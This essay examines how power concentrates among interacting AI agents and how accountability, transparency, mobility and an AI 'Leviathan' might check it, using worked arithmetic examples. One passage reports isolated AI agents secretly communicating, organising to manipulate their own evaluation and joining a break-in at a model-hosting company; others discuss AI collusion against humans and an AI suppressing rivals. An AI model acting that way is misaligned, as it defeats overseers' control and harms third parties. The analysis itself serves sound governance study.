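# Accountability, transparency and upward mobility as checks on power in multi-agent systems

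## Power among interacting agents and three ways to check it

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that each choose their own actions, with results that depend on what the others do. Traders in a market form one, as do members of a parliament. Increasingly, the agents are AI programs that pursue a task over many steps and respond to other such programs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of these agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle, and they expected such groups to spread to energy and transport networks.

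In any multi-agent system, a few agents can come to control most of the resources, decisions or information. Research on AI governance, which draws on older work on governments and markets, offers three checks against this. Accountability makes powerful agents answer for what they do, transparency makes their conduct visible, and upward mobility lets weaker agents rise and replace them. Others argue that order should come first, because an authority that others can easily replace may be too weak to keep the peace.

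For example, ten AI agents might share a budget of 1,000 hours of computing time a month. Each agent has one vote, and they elect one of themselves as allocator by simple majority. The allocator decides how many hours each agent gets.

### Power to and power over

An agent with 370 of the 1,000 hours can finish more work than an agent with 70, so it has more power *to* bring something about. Even if the allocator keeps only 100 hours for its own work, it decides what the other nine agents can do, so it has power *over* them. Political thinkers have long disagreed about which of these should be called power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts that Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future good, while Max Weber defined it as the probability that an actor can carry out its own will despite resistance.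 Worries about concentration mostly concern Weber's kind. Unless qualified, "power" will therefore mean an agent's ability to decide what happens to others or to shared resources, whether or not those others agree.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) lists three ways to exercise power over someone, and the allocator can use all of them. It can harm an agent's prospects directly by cutting its hours. It can change the agent's options, for instance by granting hours only for certain tasks. And it can influence beliefs by telling the other eight agents that a rival wasted its share. Lazar also distinguishes between power's degree (how large and robust its effects are), its scope (how much of the subject's life or choices they affect), and its concentration, which depends on how many people are subject to the same holder. When one holder has power over a whole electorate, an effect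 too small to matter to any one voter can still decide an election.

An agent can have power over others without commanding them. In the essay *Three Notions of "Power"*, John Wentworth distinguishes dominance, which makes others back down, bargaining power, which gets them to hand things over in trade, and the general ability to get what one wants. The Chinese emperor Zhu Di received shows of submission from foreign envoys and often sent them home with gifts worth more than their own, so he had much dominance but, in those exchanges, fairly little bargaining power. The ten agents can convert one kind of power into another fairly easily. An agent with spare hours can do other agents' work in return for their votes, and an allocator can award itself hours.

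### Measuring concentration

Power is concentrated when one agent or a small group holds a large share of it. The simplest measure is the largest agent's share. Another, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all the agents' percentage shares. Squaring gives large holders extra weight. Ten equal agents score 10 × 10² = 1,000, the same calculation that the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) works through for ten equal manufacturers. A single agent with all the power scores 10,000.

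| How the ten agents divide the hours | Largest share | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents at 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| One at 37%, nine at 7% | 37% | 1,810 |
| Three at 24%, seven at 4% | 24% | 1,840 |
| One at 55%, nine at 5% | 55% | 3,250 |
| Two at 46%, eight at 1% | 46% | 4,240 |

Either measure alone can mislead. The second and third rows have almost the same index, though one has a single leader and the other has three. American competition authorities use both measures when they judge mergers. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of it. Both rows exceed 1,800, but only the single leader has a share above 30%. These thresholds come from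 experience with firms and prices, and nobody has shown that they are meaningful for AI agents.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that concentration becomes overwhelming when one agent is stronger than all the others combined, because no alliance of them can then restrain it. If strength is proportional to share, this happens above one half. The agent with 37% faces nine others with 63% between them, and six of the nine are enough to outweigh it. The agent with 55% cannot be restrained even if all nine others act together.

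The index does not identify this point. The last row of the table scores higher than the row with the 55% agent, yet neither of its two largest agents outweighs all the others combined. If those two act as a bloc, however, they hold 92%, and the three agents at 24% would together hold 72%. Whether a system has passed the limit therefore depends on which agents coordinate as well as on their shares. It also depends on whether agents with fewer resources are weaker in a fight. Hendrycks points out that weapons let a physically weak human defeat a strong one, but doubts that an equivalent will be easy to find against AI systems with few vulnerabilities.

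Shares are only a stand-in for power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that power is a relation, and that treating it as something held in larger or smaller amounts hides the institutions that produce it. In the example, ten agents with 100 hours each score a reassuring 1,000, even though one of them is still the allocator. The result also depends on whether shares are counted by agent or by operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. If one operator runs six of the ten equal agents, the largest share by operator is 60% and the index rises from 1,000 to at least 4,000.

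### How power gathers

Five routes lead from an even spread to a concentrated one.

- Through cumulative advantage, an agent that already has more hours does more work, earns more credit for it and receives more hours in the next round.
- Control of information lets a few agents steer the rest, as when one agent chooses which others can communicate and so shapes what the whole group comes to agree on, a possibility that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) raises.
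- Control of appointments works more slowly: whoever decides which agents qualify for a position can fill it with allies, and Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that even promotion on past performance can concentrate power among established evaluators.
- Economies of scale favour large operators because, as Hammond and colleagues note, software copies easily and the great cost of training a model can be spread over millions of instances.
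- Deliberate seizure skips the rules altogether, for example when an agent breaks into the system that records the allocations and rewrites them.

Power is less concentrated today than it would be at the end of any of these routes. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. It predicts that advanced AI will allow far more extreme concentration, because a leading AI project that could run millions of superintelligent systems might displace human workers and so remove much of the economic and political power that most people have.

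### The three checks

Accountability is a relation in which an agent must explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. The forum may be a person, another agent or a body such as a court. This definition follows one from 2007 by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *No One to Blame* (2026) applies to AI. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, turns the definition into a three-part test: the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction such as a fine, a lower rank or exclusion. Kun judges that much of today's AI fails this test. In most writing on the subject, the forum is human. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what it would take for software agents to hold one another to account. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it must answer for,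 to avoid the sanction.

Transparency means that others can find out who an agent is, what it does and why. For the allocator, this could mean publishing its operator's name and a log of every grant of hours, with the reasons for each. Upward mobility is the real chance that an agent with little power can gain more under the system's rules. A formal right to stand for allocator is not enough if the current allocator can withhold hours from any challenger before the vote.

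Each check acts on a different quantity, and a little arithmetic shows which. Suppose the allocator can divert 10 hours a month to itself over a twelve-month term, 120 hours in all. The others have one chance in four of noticing, and if they do they fine it 200 hours. The expected loss is 50 hours, so an allocator that weighs only gain against loss will divert the hours. A fine of 600 hours would raise the expected loss to 150 and make the abuse unprofitable; that is accountability, acting on the cost of abuse. A public log that lifts the chance of notice to nine in ten would raise the loss to 180 with the fine unchanged, because transparency acts on what others know. And if a challenger can win the post after four months, the gain shrinks to 40 hours, below even the original expected loss. Upward mobility acts on how long a position lasts. In symbols, abuse pays when

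*g × T > p × s*

where *g* is the gain per month, *T* the number of months in the position, *p* the chance that others notice and *s* the sanction.

The formula is crude because it treats the four quantities as independent. In fact, a shorter term leaves less time to notice abuse, and dismissal is a lighter punishment for an allocator that was about to leave anyway. But the formula does show why no check works well alone. Even the heaviest fine deters nobody if *p* is zero, and if *s* is zero, the other agents can see the abuse but can't do anything about it.

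Mobility matters to the other two checks for a less formal reason. The nine agents that judge the allocator also get their hours from it, so they will hesitate to punish it unless another agent can take over the job. Mobility also depends on the other two. Without a record of who did what, voters cannot tell an able challenger from a merely ambitious one, and without sanctions a new allocator has the same opportunities to abuse the position as the old one. Törnberg's proposal for AI agents that edit a scientific journal combines elements of all three: editorial authority depends on demonstrated performance, the system records decisions with their reasons, and an independent appeal can overturn them.

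### Stability against openness

Rules that keep a system stable can entrench incumbents. If the ten agents require eight votes to remove an allocator, so that long computing jobs can run without a change of plan halfway through, an allocator needs only two allies to stay in office indefinitely. More open rules can let in disruption. If the agents instead hold a vote every month and admit any newcomer, long jobs may be interrupted, and one operator can enter eleven copies of a single agent and outvote the original ten.

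Transparency has a similar drawback, because agents can use what they learn about each other to coordinate. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during internal cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up their tasks and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sharing information among agents can evidently have very different effects from sharing it with the people who oversee them.

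Those who put order first in this trade-off want an authority that can restrain any single agent before they let challengers compete for the authority's position. One reader who replied to Wentworth's essay expected a society of AI agents to need some sort of monopoly on violence. Wentworth thinks dominance is crude and that highly capable agents will not rely on it much, because markets and other arrangements without a hierarchy pass information better. Lazar puts checks first, arguing that even power that serves good ends is objectionable unless the right people exercise it, under procedures that allow challenge, review and dismissal. Cranefield and Oren favour accountability among agents mainly because it helps a system learn, and consider its use against concentrated power "probably less relevant to multi-agent systems than to human society". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)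 argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability, whether decisions can be contested, and how authority works in practice.

Much of this disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is what strong agents do with their power. If they mostly use it to keep order and share the proceeds, tight checks do more harm than good, but if they mostly use it to stay strong, delaying checks is dangerous. The second is how much turnover and exposure a system can bear before its work suffers. The third is whether checks on agents also constrain the people who run them. Under Lazar's criterion, a program exercises power itself only if it can substantially affect others, could have acted differently and is outside anyone else's effective control. If an operator controls the allocator, the nine other agents can fine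 the allocator, publish its log and vote it out, but the operator can put up another of its agents at the next election.

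## The case for putting order first

The main reason for putting order first is that any check on a powerful agent needs someone who can enforce it. Suppose the ten agents fine their allocator 600 hours. The allocator runs the system that hands out the hours, so it can ignore the fine. It can also carry on as before when they publish its log, and refuse to leave when they vote it out. As Hendrycks writes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, laws matter little when nobody enforces them or when the enforcers themselves break them.

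The force that keeps order can be a ruler or an alliance of the weaker agents. The idea of such an alliance comes from the study of hunter-gatherers.

### An alliance of the weak

African great apes live in marked hierarchies, and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. Nomadic hunter-gatherers mostly do not. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) treats this as an apparent anomaly. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that hunter-gatherers, like other humans, inherit both a tendency to dominate and a dislike of being dominated. In nomadic bands, ordinary members act on that dislike by forming a large coalition that holds down anyone who tries to rule. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the weak, as a group, dominate the strong. According to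 a review in American Scientist, he coined the term so that readers would not imagine egalitarian societies as free of competition.

Members of a band keep track of one another through gossip. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists how groups respond to an overbearing leader, from criticism and ridicule to disobedience, desertion, removal and even assassination. Hunters also have a practical reason to resist bullies. They catch large game rarely and unpredictably, so families share the meat to even out the supply, and a bully who took most of it would ruin the arrangement.

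This kind of equality lasts only while the coalition stays alert. Boehm notes that hierarchy can return quickly once people settle in one place and stop insisting on equality, partly because good leaders of larger groups benefit everyone. The equality also doesn't extend to everyone, since Boehm describes these bands as egalitarian in relations among adult men and sets aside domination within families. A coalition of AI agents might likewise keep its members equal while dominating the humans outside it.

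### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks builds on Boehm's account to propose an AI "Leviathan", Hobbes's name for a body with a monopoly on legitimate force. AI agents with different goals would delegate some of their power to a common body in return for protection and order. With help from humans, it would stop any agent that tried to seize control. Hendrycks thinks incentives and regulation could help prevent a malicious AI from emerging, but that a Leviathan is the best protection against one that already exists. The technical means for AIs to cooperate openly should be built in from the start, because security is hard to add later. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool with little thought for security, and decades of patches have not fully secured it.

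Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, uses a game from the psychologist Steven Pinker to illustrate what an enforcer adds. Two agents each choose whether to keep the peace or attack. The table shows what one of them receives.

| Its choice | If the other keeps the peace | If the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 5 | −100 |
| Attack, with no enforcer | 10 | −50 |
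| Attack, with an enforcer | −5 | −250 |

Without an enforcer, each agent does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so both attack and both lose 50. The enforcer takes 15 points from a victor and 200 from each side in a war, which makes peace the better choice in either case. Penalties just above 5 and 50 would be enough if the enforcer could always collect them.

The conclusion also depends on how much the agents gain from peace. In Hendrycks's table for the game with no enforcer, two peaceful agents each get another 100 points of profit, for a total of 105. With these payoffs, no agent gains by attacking a peaceful one, and two agents that trust each other can keep the peace without an enforcer. An agent that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Agents therefore need an enforcer most when they have little to gain from dealing with each other or little reason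 to trust each other.

### When the alliance is strong enough

The more steeply power falls from a group's strongest member to its weakest, the closer the group is to the point where one agent outweighs all the others combined.

Suppose the ten agents are ranked from 1 to 10 and each agent's power is 1 divided by its rank. The leader has a power of 1, the second agent 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, for a total of 2.93, of which the leader holds 34%. The next three agents together have 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08, so an alliance of three can outweigh the leader. If power is instead 1 divided by the *square* of the rank, the leader holds 64.5% of the total. The other nine agents together have only 0.55, so no alliance can match the leader.

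| Power of each agent | Leader's share | Smallest alliance stronger than the leader | The same, if numbers count extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | 34.1% | 3 agents | 2 agents |
| 1/rank^1.5 | 50.1% | none | 2 agents |
| 1/rank² | 64.5% | none | 3 agents |

For ten agents, the tipping point is an exponent of about 1.5, where the nine followers together have slightly less power than the leader. Recruiting more weak agents does not always help. In the steepest case, even adding infinitely many agents, each weaker than the last by the same rule, would bring the followers' combined power to less than two thirds of the leader's.

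Hendrycks expects power among AIs to be very unequal, and points out that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of humanity. This shows how unequal such distributions can be, but the eight still own far less than everyone else combined. An alliance can survive great inequality as long as its middle ranks are strong.

The last column of the table allows an alliance to be stronger than the sum of its members. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) uses a rule from military theory, in which a coalition's strength is the average strength of its members times the square of their number. Under this rule, three agents of average strength are nine times as strong as one. Even in the steepest case, the second, third and fourth agents together are stronger than the leader, and all nine followers together would beat the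 leader about 83% of the time.

This may be why a band of humans can restrain its strongest member so easily. AI agents cannot rely on the same effect because, unlike a strong human, an agent with plenty of computing hours can run copies of itself. If the leader divides its power among nine copies to match its nine opponents, its chance of winning rises from 17% to 64.5%, which is its share of the total power. For AI agents, the share of computing resources probably matters more than the number of agents on each side.

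### What it costs to join

Agents that are strong enough together to challenge the allocator may still not form an alliance. If the allocator diverts 120 hours a year, each of the other nine agents loses about 13. If joining a challenge takes each of them 5 hours, all nine would gain from a successful challenge, but each would gain more by leaving the work to the others.

Gavrilets and colleagues simulated how alliances might form among individuals who do not calculate like this. Pairs came into conflict at random, bystanders who noticed could take sides, and individuals who won together became more likely to help each other later. These ties faded with time. As groups grew larger or bystanders noticed more conflicts, they jumped from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported each other. Visible conduct thus helps a group create order as well as keep it. When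 newcomers inherited the social ties of older members, a single alliance of the whole group could emerge within several generations. But when several alliances formed, the result could be as unequal as before, since an individual's success depended on which alliance it belonged to.

The weak may also prefer to join the strong. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) compiles counts of coalitions among male primates. In the largest set, 1,188 coalitions among bonnet macaques, dominant animals sided against a lower-ranking one in half of the cases, and subordinates sided against a superior in only 13%. At one chimpanzee site, 8 of 13 coalitions were against a higher-ranking animal, but across the species listed, coalitions of dominant animals were more common.

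Ihara then modelled three individuals of unequal strength, with the third deciding whom to help when the other two fight. The weaker two united against the strongest in only one of three versions, in which allies split a fixed prize according to their strength. To illustrate, suppose the strengths are 5, 3 and 2, the prize is 100 hours, and two allies fight with twice their combined strength. If the weakest agent helps the strongest, they win 82% of the time, but it gets only two sevenths of the prize, for an expected 23.5 hours. If it helps the middle agent, they win 67% of the time and it gets two fifths, for an expected 26.7 hours, so it sides with the middle agent. If allies split the prize equally, it does better with the strongest, because that side wins more often. Even when they split it by strength, it does better with the strongest if each ally would lose more than 20 hours in a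 defeat.

A designer who wants weak agents to unite against a strong one should consider what happens to those agents if they win and if they lose. Protecting them from retaliation makes resistance less risky. An ambitious leader can also use incentives to gain power, by offering each follower a generous share of the rewards.

### When the alliance becomes the danger

An alliance strong enough to stop any single agent can also do a good deal of harm. Hendrycks acknowledges that cooperation among AIs would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans, and describes the Leviathan as trading the risk from one agent for risks to the whole system. Hendrycks still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less risky than one powerful AI.

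Much of what helps agents restrain a tyrant also helps them collude. In the textbook, Hendrycks lists conditions that make collusion easier: few actors, similar goals, free communication, repeated dealings in which each can see what the others did, and a scheme that still works if some drop out. A defensive alliance would want almost all of these. The main exception is similar goals, though differing goals make defence harder too, since the members have to agree on when to act.

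Hendrycks wants humans to keep some control over the Leviathan through mutual dependence, like that between corals and the algae that live inside them. The algae supply as much as 90% of the organic material they produce in return for shelter and the compounds they need. But humans have little to offer advanced AIs. Developers could build AIs that need human wellbeing to function, but Hendrycks expects that evolutionary pressure might eventually produce AIs that get around this need.

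Power can also concentrate inside the alliance if a few AIs at the top take most of the resources or make secret deals, so an AI Leviathan would need checks of its own. Boehm saw a similar strain among humans and wrote of the "potentially explosive political tension" in any reverse dominance hierarchy (reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*). Hendrycks asks for transparent cooperation, but the proposal does not work out how outsiders could sanction the alliance or how its weaker members could replace those at the top.

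### The argument that one centre will win

Some people think it is hopeless to seek a balance of power among AIs. On this view, the first AI able to stop the others from progressing will do so, because any rival could grow into a threat. If several AIs reach that level together, they will join forces against the rest and settle matters among themselves. Either way, power ends up in a single centre, so it is more useful to ask what kind of centre it will be.

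Hendrycks describes how such an outcome could arise if one AI's abilities suddenly grew far beyond all others'. That AI could prevent the others from making the same leap, and might want to destroy any threat to its position. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses historical analogies to argue that a large enough strategic advantage makes formal checks practically irrelevant, because the stronger party changes its surroundings in ways the weaker party cannot undo.

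A single centre of power would have no rivals, so it would have no reason to rush out unsafe systems, and it could settle problems that competing agents cannot. But a single mistake or bad goal could ruin everything, and no AI of similar strength could oppose it. Humans facing several AIs might find allies among them, while a lone ruler would have little reason to cooperate with anyone.

*AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) compares the spread of AI to that of the printing press, which led to civil wars and uprisings and ultimately to the consolidation of the modern nation-state. It predicts that widespread access to powerful AI will be at least as destabilising. The example supports the claim that disorder creates a demand for stronger authority. But Europe still had many competing states for centuries after the printing press, so concluding that power will consolidate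 in a single centre requires further assumptions about growth, attack and defence.

### What a lasting balance requires

Growth matters most when it is uneven. If all ten agents grow at the same rate, the leader's share stays the same. If the leader starts with a 34% share and grows by 10% a month while the others grow by 5%, it will outweigh the other nine combined in the fifteenth month. Even a small gap in growth rates can have this effect if it persists, which depends on returns to size. If larger agents grow at higher rates, the leader pulls away. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, or if the other agents can copy what the leader discovers, they may catch up.

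Even the expectation of uneven growth can start a fight. Hendrycks explains this with bargaining theory, the study of when rivals reach a deal instead of fighting. Suppose two agents dispute a store of 100 hours. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would lose 10 hours by fighting, so each can expect 40 hours from a fight. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40. But the second agent is growing, and next month it will have an 80% chance of winning. It will then expect 70 hours from a fight and accept no less in a deal. The first agent can expect at most 30 hours if it waits, so it fights now for an expected 40.

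A binding promise from the second agent to keep to an even split would prevent the fight. Without an enforcer the promise is worthless. In general, peace can survive the shift only if

*(p₁ − p₂) × V ≤ c₁ + c₂*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the declining agent's chances of winning now and later, *V* is the value in dispute, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the costs of fighting to each side. Here the left side is 30 and the right side 20. A slower shift or a costlier war would make the balance safe, as would a third party that could enforce the promise.

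For a balance of power to last, agents must also be able to survive a first strike and retaliate, and potential attackers must know it. An agent that could gain 100 hours by a surprise attack, but would lose 300 in retaliation if the attack failed, should attack only if its chance of success is above 75%. Surprise can both raise that chance and reduce the loss from failure, as in Hendrycks's example of a nuclear strike on an enemy's nuclear weapons. If the attack destroys enough of the victim's arsenal to reduce that loss to 100 hours, the chance of success need only be above 50%.

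Cheap weapons make lasting rule by one agent less likely, and they also make an effective common defence more urgent. Hendrycks points out that simple things can bring down complex ones, as germs can kill humans, so even a very powerful AI might remain vulnerable and lose its position later. But a weak agent that can ruin a strong one can probably ruin its equals too, and Hendrycks notes that a deadly pathogen may be much easier to release than to contain.

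A single centre of power follows if growth is fast and uneven, surprise attacks usually succeed, and rivals cannot make enforceable promises. But several centres can last where leads shrink, retaliation is reliable, and war brings more losses than gains.

### Efficient centres and robust networks

In a centralised agent, one procedure settles conflicts among the parts, for instance by letting a leader decide. In a distributed agent, the parts keep their autonomy and coordinate in other ways. The AI researcher Richard Ngo regards centralised agents as more efficient and distributed ones as more robust, meaning they perform well even in situations nobody predicted. He therefore thinks that those who predict a single centre are only half right when they assume, as they tend to, that a centralised agent works better than a loose group.

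One allocator can divide 1,000 hours immediately, while the ten agents may spend many hours negotiating if they must agree. But anyone who deceives or takes over the allocator controls the whole allocation. If each agent has a 5% chance of being corrupt, a single allocator fails one time in twenty. If six of the ten must approve an allocation, and their failures are independent, the chance of a corrupt majority is about three in a million. Distributing the decision protects against corruption only if the agents fail for different reasons. If all ten are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, the chance is 5% again.

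Ngo admits that robustness is hard to define formally, since it concerns what nobody foresaw. This weakens the argument as a prediction, because a designer can measure the hours lost to negotiation but not the disasters avoided. Competition may favour the efficient agent for a long time before a rare event occurs in which the robust one does better.

Wei Dai, who has long written on how rational agents might cooperate, objects that the distinction leaves out an important case, in which agents are fully autonomous but all have the same values. They might be copies of one original, or they might have started with different values and bargained their way to a compromise. Such agents would have no reason to lie to one another, so they might coordinate better than any group with mixed values and outcompete it. Wei Dai thinks it misleading to call this centralised, since nobody in the group gives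 orders.

Ngo replies that agents can share values without trusting each other. Citizens may all hate a dictator and still fail to act together. Wei Dai answers that such citizens are mostly selfish, and each would rather let others take the risk. Ngo concedes that the example is imperfect, but maintains that even agents with identical goals may prefer to hold resources themselves because they are unsure that the others share those goals. Ngo therefore puts more weight on habits such as honesty, which can help agents cooperate even when they want different things. In some small towns, for example, sellers leave goods beside an unattended box and trust buyers to pay. Wei Dai thinks self-interest mostly explains this, because a thief who was seen would lose far more in reputation than the goods are worth.

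This dispute matters for the alliance of the weak. If Wei Dai is right, the most effective alliance may be a group of near-identical agents, which would be a single power to everyone else. On Ngo's view, a varied alliance can hold together without a ruler if its members are reliably honest or can bind themselves. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers how this might work among one agent's competing goals. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments gives its future self an excuse to do the same, so keeping them might become a stable practice. Ngo calls the idea speculative, and it is harder to extend to separate agents, which can profit from betraying one another.

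One reader of that essay is more optimistic, and expects well-coordinated defensive coalitions to detect power-seeking agents early and destroy them. The reader cites the Persian and Roman empires as successful coalition-builders that tolerated the customs of the peoples they ruled, at least if those peoples surrendered. They are odd examples of defensive coalitions, because both empires made room for variety only after conquest. Others reply to Ngo that a world of many independent AIs cannot last, as each will fight for resources until one can stop the rest. Even a critic who doubts that pluralism will last considers the unstable period important, because the rules of the later, stable order will probably be set during it.

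### One AI project or several

Governments may have to take a position on this well before any AI can dominate the others. Some proposals would merge the West's efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

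A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it might take more care. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. A single project would also have fewer systems to protect from theft and more government help in protecting them.

Each of these benefits could shrink or disappear. Teams within one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. China might respond by centralising its own efforts, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. A merged project would be harder to steal from, but thieves would have more to gain. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since rivals examine each other's systems and want to look responsible.

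Forethought worries most that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals best able to expose misconduct, and with them much of the pressure to sell advanced AI widely. It would also tie the project closely to the US government, which would make a coup easier. Fewer outside experts could notice if someone had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person. A single project could have internal checks, but these would be a matter of policy, and a project with enormous power could drop them more easily than it could get rid of rivals that must compete to survive.

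Forethought concludes, with much uncertainty, that centralising is probably harmful overall. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. Its conclusion about centralising rests partly on its view that misaligned AI is less likely to cause catastrophe than many researchers believe. Someone who feared such a catastrophe more, and who expected one careful project to make it less likely, could accept the same arguments and reach the opposite conclusion.

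Forethought also doubts that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs may leave room for only a few projects, but two can survive if revenues are more than double the cost of training. Governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. The most serious route to a single winner is an AI that speeds up its own development until nobody can catch up. Forethought suggests countering this with outside oversight of the leading project, cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

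That last measure would limit the leader's advantage to about tenfold. If strength rose in proportion to training compute, a tenfold lead would still outweigh nine rivals combined, 10 to 9, so the cap would have to be tighter or the rivals more numerous. If extra compute brings diminishing gains in strength, the same cap might be enough. In either case, somebody must impose it while the leading project is still weaker than everyone else combined, because after that point the leader has no reason to sell its weights or admit inspectors. The arithmetic behind the AI Leviathan therefore also counts against postponing all checks until order is secure, since an alliance can keep order only while power remains spread out.

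## The case for accountability

An authority strong enough to restrain every other agent is also strong enough to take their resources. Accountability is a way to keep such an authority while limiting how far it can abuse its power. Cranefield and Oren draw on the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who classes accountability among the "methods of limiting power". Lindberg argues that a party that delegates some decisions to another can take that power back if the other party gives poor reasons for its decisions.

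Kun gives the example of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. The barons were to elect 25 from among themselves as a forum. Any four of the 25 could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he refused, the 25 could enforce the charter "with all their might". The barons could make this threat because they had their own soldiers. Even so, John persuaded the pope to annul the charter that summer, and civil war followed.

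### From duty to appeal

The process has six steps. For the ten agents and their allocator, it could run as follows.

1. The agents assign a duty. They make one of themselves allocator and ask it to divide the hours according to how much work each agent has waiting.
2. The allocator records its conduct, including what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and why it chose as it did.
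3. The allocator explains itself to a forum, such as a panel of three other agents, and answers their questions.
4. The forum judges whether the allocator did its duty.
5. Consequences follow, such as a fine, removal from office or an order to make up for lost hours.
6. The allocator, or an agent that lost hours, can appeal to someone who took no part in the judgment.

The first step matters because it is often unclear afterwards who caused an outcome. People commonly assume that for any important outcome, at least one identifiable agent was involved enough, and knew enough, to be responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, in a formal model of people and AI agents acting together, that this assumption must fail once the agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold. One of its examples is a hospital system whose agents reassign ventilators based on their own forecasts, against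 the doctors' protocol. The result is a stronger objection to searching for a culprit afterwards than to deciding in advance who must answer, because a hospital can make one party answerable for the ventilators whether or not that party knew what each agent was doing.

Kun notes that work on accountable AI often leaves out the discussion in the third step. The Houston school district used a private company's algorithm to rate teachers, and relied on the ratings for dismissals and pay rises. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm arrived at a rating. The district stopped using the algorithm only after the teachers won in court, about ten years after introducing it.

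A forum must also be able to act on what it learns. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of thirty experts, lists four things a human overseer needs: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. AI agents make all four harder to ensure. The overseer may see only the final result, another company may hold the records, and the agent may act faster than anyone can review.

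Accountability need not involve punishment. Cranefield and Oren imagine an earthquake rescue in which a delivery robot arrives hours late because of an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot cites a rule that allows such requests only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The robot has done nothing wrong, so the operator changes the rule and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so that they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones stop working for lack of maintenance, and a supervisor calls the operator to account. They also warn that each inquiry takes time and that each remedy tends to add more procedure.

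Appeals clear some wrongly convicted agents, but they also clear some guilty ones. Suppose the forum and the appeal panel each reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently of each other. Without appeals, the forum convicts 10% of innocent agents and clears 10% of guilty ones. If agents can appeal against a conviction, only 1% of innocent agents remain convicted, but 19% of guilty agents are cleared. If the panel is a copy of the forum and makes the same mistakes, appeals don't change any verdicts.

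### Making abuse unprofitable

By the earlier formula, an agent that weighs only gain against loss will refrain from an abuse with a total gain of *G* if

*p × S > G*

With a gain of 10 hours and a chance of proof *p* of 0.2, the sanction *S* must exceed 50 hours.

Power shifts every term in the agent's favour. An allocator can divert more hours than an ordinary agent, so *G* is larger. It keeps the records and may help choose the monitors, so *p* is smaller. It can also delay or refuse payment, so the forum collects less than the full sanction. The table shows the combined effect of these advantages.

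| Position of the agent | Gain | Chance of proof | Share of the sanction collected | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 10 hours | 0.2 | all | 50 hours |
| Can divert twice as much | 20 hours | 0.2 | all | 100 hours |
| Also controls the records | 20 hours | 0.1 | all | 200 hours |
| Also resists payment | 20 hours | 0.1 | half | 400 hours |

The last figure exceeds what an agent with 37% of the hours receives in a month. Kun makes a similar point about the people and companies that run powerful AI, who might refuse to be accountable. Car makers accept inspections because the law requires them, and makers of networking equipment accept tests because customers won't buy devices that fail to connect. Neither legal nor customer pressure yet works reliably on AI. Powerful organisations can also arrange audits that look strict but change nothing, which critics call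 audit-washing.

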